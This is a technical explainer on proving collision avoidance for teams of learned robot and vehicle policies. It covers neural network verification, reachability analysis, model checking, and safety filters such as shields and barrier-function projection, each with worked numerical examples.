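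Mixing the 38 rules usually failed, and the largest compatible group had five rules. Eighteen rules yield to the left, 16 yield to the right and four yield to both sides. Li and colleagues found that collisions between left-yielding and right-yielding robots were unavoidable. For this reason alone, at least 41 percent of the possible pairs of different rules are incompatible, which would matter if two warehouses using different rules merged their fleets. Nobody trained these rules with a reward, but separate training runs can also settle on different conventions.

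Cars can be incompatible even when there is no dispute over who yields. Li and colleagues also analysed cars that follow one another and brake in an emergency. To illustrate, suppose two car models drive at 10 metres per second with a gap of 10 metres and react after 0.9 seconds. One brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the other at 8. Each stops with a metre to spare when it follows a car of the same model. If the weaker braker follows the stronger one, it needs 21.5 metres to stop but has only 16.25, so it crashes.

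Other agents may even try to cause a collision. In *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods*, Nouwou Mindom, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to cross a six-by-six grid while an adversary learned to hit it. The agent gained 100 points for arriving and lost 100 for a collision, while the adversary gained 100 for a collision. The researchers found that moving adversaries can badly harm the learned policy. Changes to the reward and the learning algorithm reduced the number of collisions. No policy can keep an agent clear of every vehicle that tries to ram it, so a guarantee has to include assumptions about what the other agents may do.

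### The real machines and maps may differ

A policy learns only from what happens in the simulator. Suppose a simulated car brakes at 6 metres per second squared and learns to stop from 10 metres per second with one metre to spare. If the real brakes are 20 percent weaker, the stopping distance grows from 8.3 to 10.4 metres, and the car hits the obstacle even though the reward function hasn't changed.

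Maps and team sizes matter too, as the twelvefold rise in collisions on an unfamiliar map showed. Researchers rarely test teams under realistic conditions. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to robot swarms. Only 8 percent included outdoor experiments, and only 1 percent used more than three drones outdoors. Their own eight drones received a satellite position eight times a second, and a drone flying at 5 metres per second would move about 0.6 metres between readings. A policy trained only with exact, current positions has never had to allow for that movement.

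### Checking a single decision

A verifier takes the finished network and tries to prove a statement about every input in some range. Many networks consist of neurons that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, a function called ReLU. A tiny network of this kind could set a robot's speed from the gap d to the robot in front:

speed = ReLU(d − 0.5) − ReLU(d − 1.5).

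The robot stands still at gaps of up to 0.5 metres, and its speed rises to 1 metre per second as the gap grows to 1.5 metres. A verifier might have to prove that the speed never exceeds 1 metre per second for gaps between 1 and 2 metres. A fast method bounds each neuron separately. The first neuron lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the speed, which is the first minus the second, is at most 1.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the statement.

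An exact method considers two cases. Below 1.5 metres, the second neuron is zero and the speed is d − 0.5, which is at most 1. Above 1.5 metres, the speed is exactly 1, so the statement holds in both cases. But each neuron that could be either on or off can double the number of cases, so 80 such neurons give up to 2⁸⁰ cases (about 10²⁴). Good solvers discard most of them early, but no known method does so reliably for every network.

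Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A simplified version of the argument turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of conditions such as "a or b or c". The term

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if all three variables are false. To express "not a", the network uses 1 − a. Another term, 2 · ReLU(a − 0.5) + 2 · ReLU(0.5 − a), equals 1 only if a is exactly 0 or 1, and is smaller for values in between. A network that adds up all these terms for m conditions and n variables can output m + n only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any network's output stays below a given number would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and nobody knows a method that does.

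*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) reports that exact verification takes so much computation that developers usually run it after training. Faster methods never certify an unsafe system as safe, but they may fail to certify a safe one. In 2023, Garg and colleagues described verification as generally intractable for networks with more than a few hundred neurons.

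### From one decision to a whole run

A collision usually results from many decisions, so a proof has to combine the network with the robots' motion. Reachability analysis computes which states the combined system can reach. Forward reachability starts with a set of possible states, computes a set that is certain to contain every state one step later, and repeats this for each further step. If none of these sets contains a collision, the team is safe over those steps.

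The sets have simple shapes, such as boxes, to keep the calculation manageable, so they also include states the system can never reach. In one example from Phillips and colleagues, boxes computed in a thousandth of a second overlapped, which indicated a possible collision between two drones. With fifty times as much computing time, the program found smaller boxes that did not overlap. This program checks the drones' predicted motion during flight and does not analyse a learned policy in advance.

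More computing time doesn't always help prove a policy safe. In *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024) describe a robot that can pass a stationary one on either side. A convex set that contains both paths also contains the stationary robot between them, so forward reachability fails to prove safety even though no simulated run ended in a collision.

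Backward reachability starts from the collisions instead. Let C be the set of relative positions in which two robots touch, and let P be the set from which their policies lead into C at the next step. If a calculation shows that P lies inside C, then two robots that are not touching are outside P, so they will not be touching one step later. The same reasoning applies to every later step as long as the robots stay within the region the calculation covers, so one calculation is enough for a run of any length. This method proves the example with the stationary robot safe. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, had already used backward reachability to certify a simplified ground robot when forward reachability failed.

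Dong and colleagues then tested two moving robots whose networks had learned to imitate a geometric avoidance method closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001. An 11-second calculation still showed that P extended outside C. The robots could collide when the second was to the lower right of the first, because their paths to their goals then crossed. Random simulations confirmed that some of these states led to collisions. The calculated set also included states that two million simulations had not shown to be unsafe, though some of these may be false alarms.

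These networks learned by imitation, but the calculation uses only the finished network, so it would work the same way after training with a reward. A low average error didn't make the imitation-trained networks safe, and a high average return wouldn't prove that a reward-trained network is safe either.

### Why teams are harder to verify

Another method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, can compute the largest set of states from which a team can stay safe. In its usual form, it divides the state space into a grid and stores a number for every cell. Each robot in the circle test has two state variables for position and one for heading. With 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per cell, the grid grows with the number of robots as follows.

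| Robots | State variables | Grid cells | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes |
| 2 | 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes |
| 4 | 12 | 10²⁴ | 4 trillion terabytes |

Only the robots' positions relative to each other matter for a collision between them, so the grid can leave out three variables. This reduces the grid for two robots to a million cells, but four robots still need 10¹⁸. A learned policy also steers towards a goal, so checking a particular policy adds the goals as variables. Li and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated Hamilton–Jacobi methods only on small teams or on large ones with a special structure, such as vehicles that plan their routes one after another.

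A neural network can replace the grid, but someone then has to verify the network. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) did this for small systems, including a simple vehicle and a robot arm. Before verification, one trained network classified part of a hazard as safe.

Another way to limit the growth is to check robots in pairs. Ten robots form 45 pairs, and Dong and colleagues needed an average of 322 seconds per pair for networks with two layers of 20 neurons. Checking all the pairs would take about four hours in sequence or a few minutes in parallel. This test measured only computing time, because nobody had trained the ten robots to avoid one another.

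A pairwise check still has to account for the other robots, because a third robot can make one of the pair swerve into the other. Dong and colleagues allow the remaining robots to be anywhere in the permitted region, which keeps the proof valid but can produce more false alarms. Their policies also receive the full joint state. Policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning usually receive only local observations, and Dong and colleagues leave that case to future work.

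When robots observe only their surroundings, their sets of neighbours change as they move. Eight robots form 28 pairs, each either within sensing range or not, so there are up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) patterns of neighbours. Many are geometrically impossible, but a proof has to cover the rest and the switches between them. When a new robot comes into range, the network's input can change abruptly, and so can the action. Garg and colleagues add that the number of robots may be unknown in advance, so a useful guarantee should hold for teams of different sizes.

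### Checking a simplified model

Model checking avoids continuous motion by describing the team as a finite set of states, with a probability for each transition between them. A program explores every reachable state and computes the probability of an event such as two drones eventually colliding. Farooq and Iqbal used this method on the target-capturing drones, which move on a grid of 20 by 20 cells.

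They recorded 100,000 decisions of the trained networks and fitted a decision tree to each drone's choices. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, for example about the distance to the nearest target, that ends in an action. With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 percent of cases. The model checker then examined two drones at a time and represented the other three by probabilities estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. Adding up the results for all ten pairs gave a collision probability of 0.3 percent per run, below the limit of 1 percent. The collision rate in simulations of the original networks was 0.2 percent.

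This is useful evidence, but it does not prove that the networks meet the limit. The trees differ from the networks in about one decision in fifty, and the general bound on how much this can change the collision probability is too loose to help. The behaviour of the other drones is also an estimate. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim a provable upper limit, and they state that their results do not cover other distributions of starting positions.

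The paper's error calculation also contains a mistake. For seven drones, the paper allows an error of up to 0.08 percentage points for each of 21 pairs, or 1.68 points in total, and concludes that the result stays well below 1 percent. But adding 1.68 points to the calculated 0.41 percent gives 2.09 percent. The same allowance per pair gives 1.1 percent for five drones, also above the limit.

The model may also miss collisions, because it counts one only when two drones occupy the same cell. If two neighbouring drones swap cells in a single step, the model counts no collision, although real drones might hit each other on the way.

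*Reinforcement Learning with Quantitative Verification for Assured Multi-Agent Policies* (Riley, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler model for two robots that patrol a nuclear plant. Its states record which room each robot is in and how often each room has been visited. A model checker finds a plan that meets limits on battery use and radiation damage, and the robots then learn within that plan. Riley and colleagues stress that the guarantee may not hold if the model leaves out something important. This model leaves out the robots' movements between rooms, so it cannot show whether they would collide in a hallway.

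In the test with the learning adversary, the model's states were the agent's locations and did not include the adversary's position. The computed probabilities therefore apply to how the adversary behaved while Nouwou Mindom and colleagues collected the data, and a new adversary would require a new model.

### What a missing proof means

A particular reward-trained policy may still be safe. Training may miss the highest-reward policy and find a slower one that never collides. A real team may also never enter the states in which its policy would fail. But we can't determine from the reward alone whether a given team will avoid collisions.

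It may still be possible to certify such policies. In 2023, Garg and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to apply neural-network verification to multi-agent systems. *Scalable Forward Reachability Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) presented a method for teams and demonstrated it on a platoon of vehicles and a power network. The pairwise checks and the drone model came later. These results still do not cover a team like the 32 robots in the circle test, which move continuously, sense only part of their surroundings and keep changing neighbours. A May 2026 tutorial by Goodall and colleagues lists proofs for neural controllers with complex dynamics among the field's research questions.

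Developers can make verification easier by using smaller networks or by including verification in training. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* computes reachable sets at every training step and penalizes the network if those sets touch an obstacle. Such a penalty can make a later proof more likely to succeed, but developers still have to verify the finished network.

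A successful proof would also remove the need to show that the penalty was large enough or that training found the best policy. The backward calculation of Dong and colleagues uses the robots' dynamics, the weights of their networks, a limit on measurement errors and a definition of a collision, but not the reward.

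## Guarantees from filters around the learned policy

Proving that a whole team of networks is safe is usually infeasible, but a developer can avoid the problem by adding a safety filter. The filter checks each action just before a robot executes it and changes any that fail. The proof is then about the filter and the robots' dynamics, so it holds for any policy, even an untrained one. The policy still affects how quickly the robots reach their goals.

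When the learned policy proposes an unsafe action, a shield replaces it with one from a backup policy, while a projection filter moves it to the nearest safe action.

### Switching to a backup

*MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) uses a simple backup policy in which the robots brake as hard as possible and then stand still. The paper calls a state recoverable if all robots could brake from it and stop without a collision. At each step, the program simulates one step of the learned actions, followed by braking. If the state after the learned actions is recoverable, the robots carry out those actions.

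When some robots fail the check, MAMPS makes only those robots brake, because braking every robot would let one risky proposal stop the whole team. It then repeats the simulation, because a braking robot can get in another's way. In an example from the paper, the middle one of three robots is about to hit an obstacle. Once it brakes, the robot on its right would run into it, so that robot has to brake too. The robot on the left can continue.

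For a team of 20 robots, testing every combination of braking and driving would take about a million simulations. MAMPS needs at most 21, because after each failed check it makes at least one more robot brake, or all of them if no further robot fails.

The proof is by induction. If the current state is recoverable, the whole team can brake without a collision. After one step of braking, the rest of the manoeuvre is still collision-free, so the new state is recoverable too. Making everyone brake is therefore always an acceptable option for the program.

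In simulations with three or four robots and as many obstacles, the shield kept every robot safe in all 500 episodes of each setting. Without it, fewer than half the robots stayed safe throughout an episode in the most crowded setting, although their training reward included a collision penalty. Shielded teams of three reached nearly as many goals as unshielded ones, but shielded teams of four reached clearly fewer, probably because they had to brake more often. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the shield reduced the number of goals reached, since an unshielded robot could collide and still count as having reached its goal.

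### Moving to the nearest safe action

A projection filter changes an action only as much as necessary. Suppose two robots face each other on a line. Their centres are 1.0 metre apart and must stay at least 0.4 metres apart, so the margin h is 0.6 metres. For robots that can change speed instantly, the barrier condition limits how fast the margin may shrink:

closing speed ≤ α · h.

With α = 1 per second, the robots may approach each other at no more than 0.6 metres per second. Their policies propose speeds of 1 and −1, which is a closing speed of 2. The filter solves

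minimize (v₁ − 1)² + (v₂ + 1)²
subject to v₁ − v₂ ≤ 0.6.

The closing speed has to fall by 1.4 metres per second. The sum of the squared changes is smallest when the robots split this equally, at 0.98 compared with 1.96 if one robot made the whole change. Each robot therefore slows down by 0.7 metres per second, which gives filtered velocities of 0.3 and −0.3 metres per second.

If the policies keep proposing full speed, the filter repeats the same kind of correction and the margin shrinks as 0.6 · e⁻ᵗ, with t in seconds.

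| Time | Distance between centres | Speed of each robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 m | 0.30 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.62 m | 0.11 m/s |
| 2 s | 0.48 m | 0.04 m/s |
| 3 s | 0.43 m | 0.015 m/s |
| 5 s | 0.40 m | 0.002 m/s |

The filter prevents a collision but causes a deadlock, in which the robots slow to a stop and never reach their goals. The result satisfies the safety requirement but not the liveness requirement.

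Robots on an open floor could go around each other, but this correction acts only along the line between their centres. If two robots head exactly towards each other, neither the proposals nor the corrections contain any sideways motion. Gadipudi and colleagues add a sideways component to the controller that supplies example actions for training. This component steers each robot to its own left, so two robots that meet head-on move to opposite sides. Even so, with their filter, only 95 percent of robots reached their goals in the scenes with three robots and four obstacles.

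Projection can also be applied to a whole planned path. *Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (Safaoui, Vinod and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy for a single drone in a room with fixed obstacles. The reward contains no term for other drones. During flight, a central computer predicts each drone's path under this policy and finds the smallest corrections that keep the drones apart. Because only the filter handles encounters between drones, the policy needs no retraining when more drones are added.

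An earlier version assumed that everything was known exactly. The newer one allows for noise in the motion and the measurements, so it limits the probability of a collision at each step. A designer who accepts a 1 percent risk for a pair of drones over a 20-step plan can allow 0.05 percent per step. But the same per-step limit adds up to 50 percent over a flight of 1,000 steps.

### Safe actions at every later step

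A filter needs recursive feasibility, which means that if it finds a safe action now, it will find one at every later step.

Robots that can stop instantly have this property in the example above. Standing still leaves every margin unchanged, so it always satisfies the condition, even with many robots. Real vehicles need time to brake. In the earlier example of two cars on a narrow road, the one-step barrier condition did not require braking until the brakes were too weak to satisfy it. A filter enforcing this condition would then have no permitted action left and would lose its guarantee.

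Xu and colleagues solve this problem with the backup value B, the smallest margin during a simulated stop by all vehicles. Their filter requires

B(next state) ≥ (1 − λ) · B(state).

Braking always meets this condition when B is nonnegative, because the smallest margin over the rest of a stop cannot fall as the stop continues. The filter therefore has a permitted action at every step.

A shield of the MAMPS kind requires only that B stay nonnegative, which corresponds to λ = 1. If the same two cars drive towards each other at 10 metres per second and start with a margin of 24 metres, the shield allows full speed at margins of 24, 22 and 20 metres. At 18 metres it does not, and both cars brake at 6 metres per second squared and stop with 0.3 metres to spare. With λ = 0.2, the projection filter slows the cars earlier and more gently, at about 2.2 metres per second squared at 24 metres and at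 2.8 one step later.

The exact optimization problem is hard to solve because the permitted actions can form an irregular set. Xu and colleagues' program solves a simplified version and then checks the result against the exact conditions. If the result fails, the program tries up to three corrections and brakes if none of them passes. The guarantee therefore depends on the exact check, and an inaccurate solution causes only some unnecessary braking.

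### Constraints that conflict

Two vehicles that can avoid each other may no longer be able to when a third arrives. For example, an aircraft might be able to avoid one neighbour only by turning left and another only by turning right. Each pair is safe on its own, but the aircraft cannot avoid both neighbours at once. Control theorists call such a state a leaky corner.

In *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) study this problem for drones and air taxis. They can compute the exact safe set for two air taxis in under an hour, but computing it for every possible group is intractable. Their method therefore has three layers. A learned policy tries to avoid encounters with several vehicles at once. If one occurs, the program picks the most urgent neighbour, and a filter corrects the action for that pair.

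The policy's reward uses a conflict range, the distance beyond which a vehicle can avoid another whatever the other does. One neighbour inside the range brings no penalty, because the pair filter can handle it. With two or more inside, the vehicle loses reward for each one that is getting closer. This penalty discourages a situation in which the filter might fail, so it can be much milder than a penalty for every close pass.

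The method still guarantees safety only for pairs. In one simulation, eight drones trained in teams of four had to cross between two lines. They stayed at least the required half metre apart in all 25 episodes, while a filter based on a hand-designed barrier function let them get closer than that in 8.8 percent of the recorded moments. But 25 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 11 percent of episodes.

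The air taxis were harder to keep apart because they have to fly at 30 metres per second or faster and can turn only slowly. When eight routes merged into one, vehicles were closer than the required 460 metres in 0.021 percent of recorded moments, compared with 0.055 percent under a policy trained without the filter or the penalty. At a crossing of two routes, the new training barely reduced this share, from 0.058 to 0.056 percent. Average travel times fell by about a third in both cases.

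Xu and colleagues' cars avoid the conflict because one joint manoeuvre, in which they all brake, satisfies all the constraints at once. Air taxis in winged flight cannot use that backup because they cannot stop.

### Dividing a constraint between two vehicles

The filter in the two-robot example needs both robots' proposals before it can correct either one. A team of 20 has 190 pairs. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 milliseconds for each joint calculation, a third of their control period, excluding the time needed to collect the data.

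A simple alternative is to give each robot half of the permitted closing speed, so that the robots no longer have to exchange proposals. In the example, each may approach at up to 0.3 metres per second, so the sum can never exceed 0.6. However, if one robot stands still, the other is limited to 0.3 when it could drive at 0.6 under a central filter.

Halving the spare distance between two robots becomes unreliable over a longer prediction, because the distance between them doesn't change in proportion to each robot's movement. Suppose two round robots would stop with their centres 1.0 metre apart if both braked now, and a filter requires 0.7 metres. Each robot may use half of the difference, or 0.15 metres. One robot considers an action that would move its stopping point 0.3 metres towards the other's and 0.5 metres north. If the other robot brakes as planned, they stop 0.86 metres apart,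 a reduction of 0.14 metres, so the action passes. The other robot considers the mirror-image action, also to the north, which passes too. If both carry out their actions, they stop 0.4 metres apart.

Xu and colleagues prevent this by fixing the direction of measurement in advance. For each future step, both cars compute the line along which their braking predictions are closest, and each may use only its share of the permitted movement along that line. In the example, each robot moves 0.3 metres towards the other, twice its share, so both actions fail the check.

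Any two shares that add up to one preserve the guarantee. Xu and colleagues give a larger share to a vehicle when the other is in front of it. A car 10 metres behind another gets 76 percent, because the leading car can make little use of its share. At each step, each car needs only one broadcast of the other cars' positions, speeds and routes, and it considers only the cars it could reach before stopping. With 50 vehicles on a roundabout, the calculation took 8 milliseconds on average. A central version took longer than the available 100 milliseconds with 20 or more vehicles.

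### Twelve settings on two maps

To test the filters, Xu and colleagues chose ten policies that drove fast and collided often, all trained with the time-to-collision reward for only a fifth of the usual time. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on the roundabout and three at the intersection. In the table, a run counts as having lost its guarantee if, at any step, braking would no longer have kept all the required margins.

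| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Emergency braking per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Arrivals per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| Five one-step filters | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.75 to 1.12 |
| Fixed look-ahead, half split | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
| Look-ahead to standstill, half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 | 1.21 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
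| Look-ahead to standstill, central | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Look-ahead to standstill, simplified vehicle shape | 0 | 0 of 60 | 6.9 | 1.20 |
| Look-ahead to standstill, fixed direction | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

Every collision with a one-step filter followed a step at which the filter's optimization problem had no solution. These filters had to relax their conditions in 18 to 59 percent of steps. Even with exact vehicle shapes, a one-step filter allowed 0.61 collisions per kilometre, while a filter with simplified shapes and a look-ahead to standstill prevented all collisions.

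Sixty runs without a collision would be weak evidence of safety on their own, since a filter that failed in 5 percent of runs could produce the same result by chance. The third column shows that both filters with a half split sometimes reached states from which their own backup manoeuvre was no longer safe. They avoided collisions in those states only because the other vehicles happened not to move in a way that would have caused one.

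Avoiding collisions also increased throughput, since fewer cars had to restart. The shield let nearly as many cars through as the projection filters, but with far more abrupt braking. On the roundabout with 16 cars, the shield's rate works out to about ten emergency-braking commands per second, compared with one every two seconds for the last filter in the table.

Values of λ from 0.1 to 1 all prevented collisions, and only 0.1 noticeably reduced throughput. The filter's guarantee applies to both maps, whereas the safety learned through the reward declined sharply on the unfamiliar one.

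### What the proofs assume

| Filter | What the proof covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (MAMPS) | No collisions at any step | Exact model without noise; central computer that knows the full joint state; recoverable start |
| Safaoui and colleagues | Limits on the probability of each collision at each step | Linear motion; normally distributed noise of known size; central computer |
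| Choi and colleagues | Safe distance between two vehicles | Exact model; both vehicles cooperate |
| Xu and colleagues | No collisions at the moments when the filter runs | Exact model; all vehicles cooperate; reliable communication without delay; recoverable start |

Small errors in timing or braking can exceed the safety clearance. Xu and colleagues keep vehicles at least 10 centimetres apart. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car moves 1.4 metres during a message delay of a tenth of a second. If its brakes slow it at 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, it needs another 3.2 metres to stop. Designers can enlarge the clearance or include such errors in the prediction, but the proof then needs a stated limit on their size.

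When a vehicle enters later, the team must also remain in a recoverable state. If a car pulls out of a driveway two metres in front of a moving car, no filter can prevent the collision.

Cooperation is an especially strong assumption on public roads, where pedestrians don't broadcast their routes or run a filter. Choi and colleagues describe a version of the filter that plans for the worst action the other party could take. It protects against an uncooperative neighbour, but it has to react earlier and keep a larger distance.

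### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter also changes what a policy learns during training. In the two-robot example, proposals of 1 and −1 lead to the same motion as proposals of 0.3 and −0.3, so they receive the same reward. Nothing in the data shows that the faster proposals are dangerous, even though without the filter they would bring the robots to their minimum distance after 0.3 seconds.

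This explains the 98.3 percent collision rate that Gadipudi and colleagues found after removing the filter from one of their trained teams. The team had learned with soft actor-critic, which moves the policy towards the actions its critic estimates to have the highest value. Because the filter had corrected all unsafe proposals, the critic could overestimate their value and no training data would correct the error.

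A designer can supply that evidence by penalizing the corrections themselves. In each step, Xu and colleagues subtract

3 · Δt · (|change in acceleration| / v_max + |change in steering rate| / δ_max),

where Δt is 0.1 seconds, v_max is the speed limit and δ_max is the largest steering angle. If the filter changes constant speed into full braking, the car loses 0.13 points. An unsafe proposal now lowers the return even though no collision follows.

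They used this penalty to fine-tune the ten unsafe policies on both maps with the filter switched on. None of the 20 training runs had a collision. The table compares this with other training methods, and its last column gives the collision rate after training with the filter switched off.

| Fine-tuning method | Collisions per km during training | Collisions per km afterwards, no filter |
|---|---|---|
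| No filter, time-to-collision reward | 2.29 | 0.59 |
| One-step filter, intervention penalty | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Shield, intervention penalty | 0 | 0.04 |
| Look-ahead filter, intervention penalty | 0 | 0.04 |

Before fine-tuning, the collision rate without a filter was 0.89, compared with 1.39 for the same policies in the filter comparison, so rates from the two tests are not directly comparable. Within the fine-tuning test, the look-ahead filter reduced collisions by 95 percent. Arrivals rose from 0.86 to 1.02 per second, so the cars did not avoid collisions by standing still. With the filter back on, it changed 6.1 percent of actions instead of 13.7 percent.

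The backup-horizon reward lowered the rate about as much without a filter, but caused 0.96 collisions per kilometre during training. These collisions matter little in a simulator, but would rule out training on real vehicles.

In Gadipudi and colleagues' tests with three robots and four obstacles, a barrier reward that also penalized corrections kept most robots from reaching their goals. The robots were trained from scratch with a different algorithm, whereas the cars could already complete their routes. That difference in starting point may explain why penalizing corrections helped the cars but not the robots in these crowded scenes.

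Choi and colleagues avoid excessive caution by leaving the filter off for the first half of training, then gradually increasing the safety distance from zero. In flights with three real drones, a team trained this way finished in 13 seconds, while a team that trained without the filter but flew with it took 25 seconds. The filter had kept one of the slower team's drones away from a busy waypoint, so the drone missed it and had to come round again.

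### Fine-tuned cars and human drivers

Xu and colleagues also compared their fine-tuned policies, with the filter on, to human drivers. They replaced each of 1,264 recorded cars and vans on the roundabout with a simulated vehicle that started at the same time, place and speed. The simulated vehicles covered 115 kilometres without a collision, and braking would have kept them safe at every step.

| | Human drivers | Policies with filter |
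|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Stopped before entering the roundabout | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Time gap at which half entered first | 3.89 s | 1.39 s |
| Median jerk (change in acceleration) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

About 90 percent of the time saved came before vehicles entered the roundabout. The policies entered smaller gaps, sometimes forcing a car already on the roundabout to brake. In one scene, one such car slowed from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. The filter has no rule about right of way, so it permits any entry that leaves everyone able to stop safely.

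The comparison also favours the policies in another way. Every simulated car had access to the others' positions, speeds and routes and could rely on them to brake, whereas human drivers had to guess whether an approaching car would leave at the next exit. The researchers also selected periods without pedestrians or cyclists. The result therefore shows what connected vehicles might gain on a road reserved for them, but not how the policies would perform among human drivers.

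### Copying the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues use the filter only during training, so that robots can later act without communicating or solving a joint optimization problem. They first change the learning algorithm so that the critic evaluates only actions the robots executed, all of which passed through the filter. The policy then imitates these actions, with more weight on those that led to better results than expected.

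Filtered robots rarely get into dangerous situations, which leaves a gap in the training data. The researchers fill it with artificial situations in which a robot is within 0.6 metres of another robot, an obstacle or a wall and is heading towards it. The researchers also add states from earlier runs, some with random changes. In each of these states, the filter corrects a simple goal-seeking action, and the policy learns to reproduce the corrected action.

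This process, called distillation, reduces the reward's influence on the policy. In the table, none of the four versions had any collisions in the setting they trained on, which had three robots and four obstacles.

| Weight on copying the filter | Robots at their goals, 3 robots | Episodes with a collision, 16 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.9% | 36.0% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 18.3% |
| 50 | 93.4% | 7.0% |
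| 100 | 93.3% | 1.3% |

A developer who tested only teams of three would choose the smallest weight, because it gave the best arrival rate without collisions, but the policy trained with that weight collided most often in teams of 16.

The method comes with a proof about imperfect copying. Suppose the unfiltered policy lets a margin h shrink faster than the barrier condition allows, by at most ν metres per second. If the robots start with a nonnegative margin and can change speed instantly, then at every later time

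h ≥ −ν/α.

In the two-robot example, an excess of 0.1 metres per second can reduce the distance from 0.40 to 0.30 metres, but no further, however long it lasts. The condition permits less speed as the margin shrinks, which counteracts the continuing error. Gadipudi and colleagues use α = 3 and an extra margin of 0.2 metres between robots, so two robots cannot collide if the excess stays below 0.6 metres per second.

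A training loss measures average errors, so it cannot show that every error stays below this limit. To obtain a probability, the proof needs a coverage assumption. The deployed team may visit any group of states at most C times as often as those states appear among the distillation examples. For a given obstacle or pair of robots, the probability of a collision at one step is then at most

C · (average of ν²) / (α · extra margin)².

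If the examples don't include a situation that occurs in use, no finite C satisfies the assumption. Larger teams can create such situations. The actions of one policy, trained with robots that change speed instantly, typically differed from the filter's by 0.49 metres per second on the training examples. In teams of 16, the difference rose to 1.70 metres per second, and 16 percent of episodes contained a collision.

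Even with good coverage, the bound can be too loose to help. Obstacles have an extra margin of only 0.075 metres. For one five-robot policy, Gadipudi and colleagues measured a typical excess of 0.05 metres per second, which gives a bound of about 4 percent per step for each obstacle. Summed over an episode of 1,000 steps, the bound is far above 1. If the training loss is used instead of the measured excess, the bound exceeds 1 at a single step. In tests, this policy collided in 0.7 percent of episodes.

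The proof is also much weaker for robots with limited acceleration. At the time step used, an additional error term can use up almost the entire 10-centimetre margin. The drones flew with policies of this type, so their 17 successful flights out of 18 are test results, not instances of a proven guarantee. In the failed flight, the policy directed two drones towards each other in a narrow opening, and they touched.

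### Learned barriers

A network can also learn the barrier function. Training adjusts the network until it satisfies the barrier condition in sampled states, and each robot then uses its output to choose safe actions. This removes the need to design a backup or calculate a safe set for each type of vehicle. Because the network takes only nearby robots as input, every robot in a large team can run the same network.

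According to Xu and colleagues, a method of this kind called GCBF+ has worked with more than a thousand agents, but nobody has verified its barriers. If the network assigns a positive margin to a state in which a collision is unavoidable, the robots can enter that state while satisfying every check. A formal guarantee would require proof that the condition holds in all relevant states, which is the verification problem that filters were meant to avoid.

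Choi and colleagues included DGPPO, which also learns a barrier function, in their eight-drone test. All the drones reached their goals, but they were less than half a metre apart in 9.1 percent of recorded moments. In teams of four, the size used in training, the figure was 0.04 percent.
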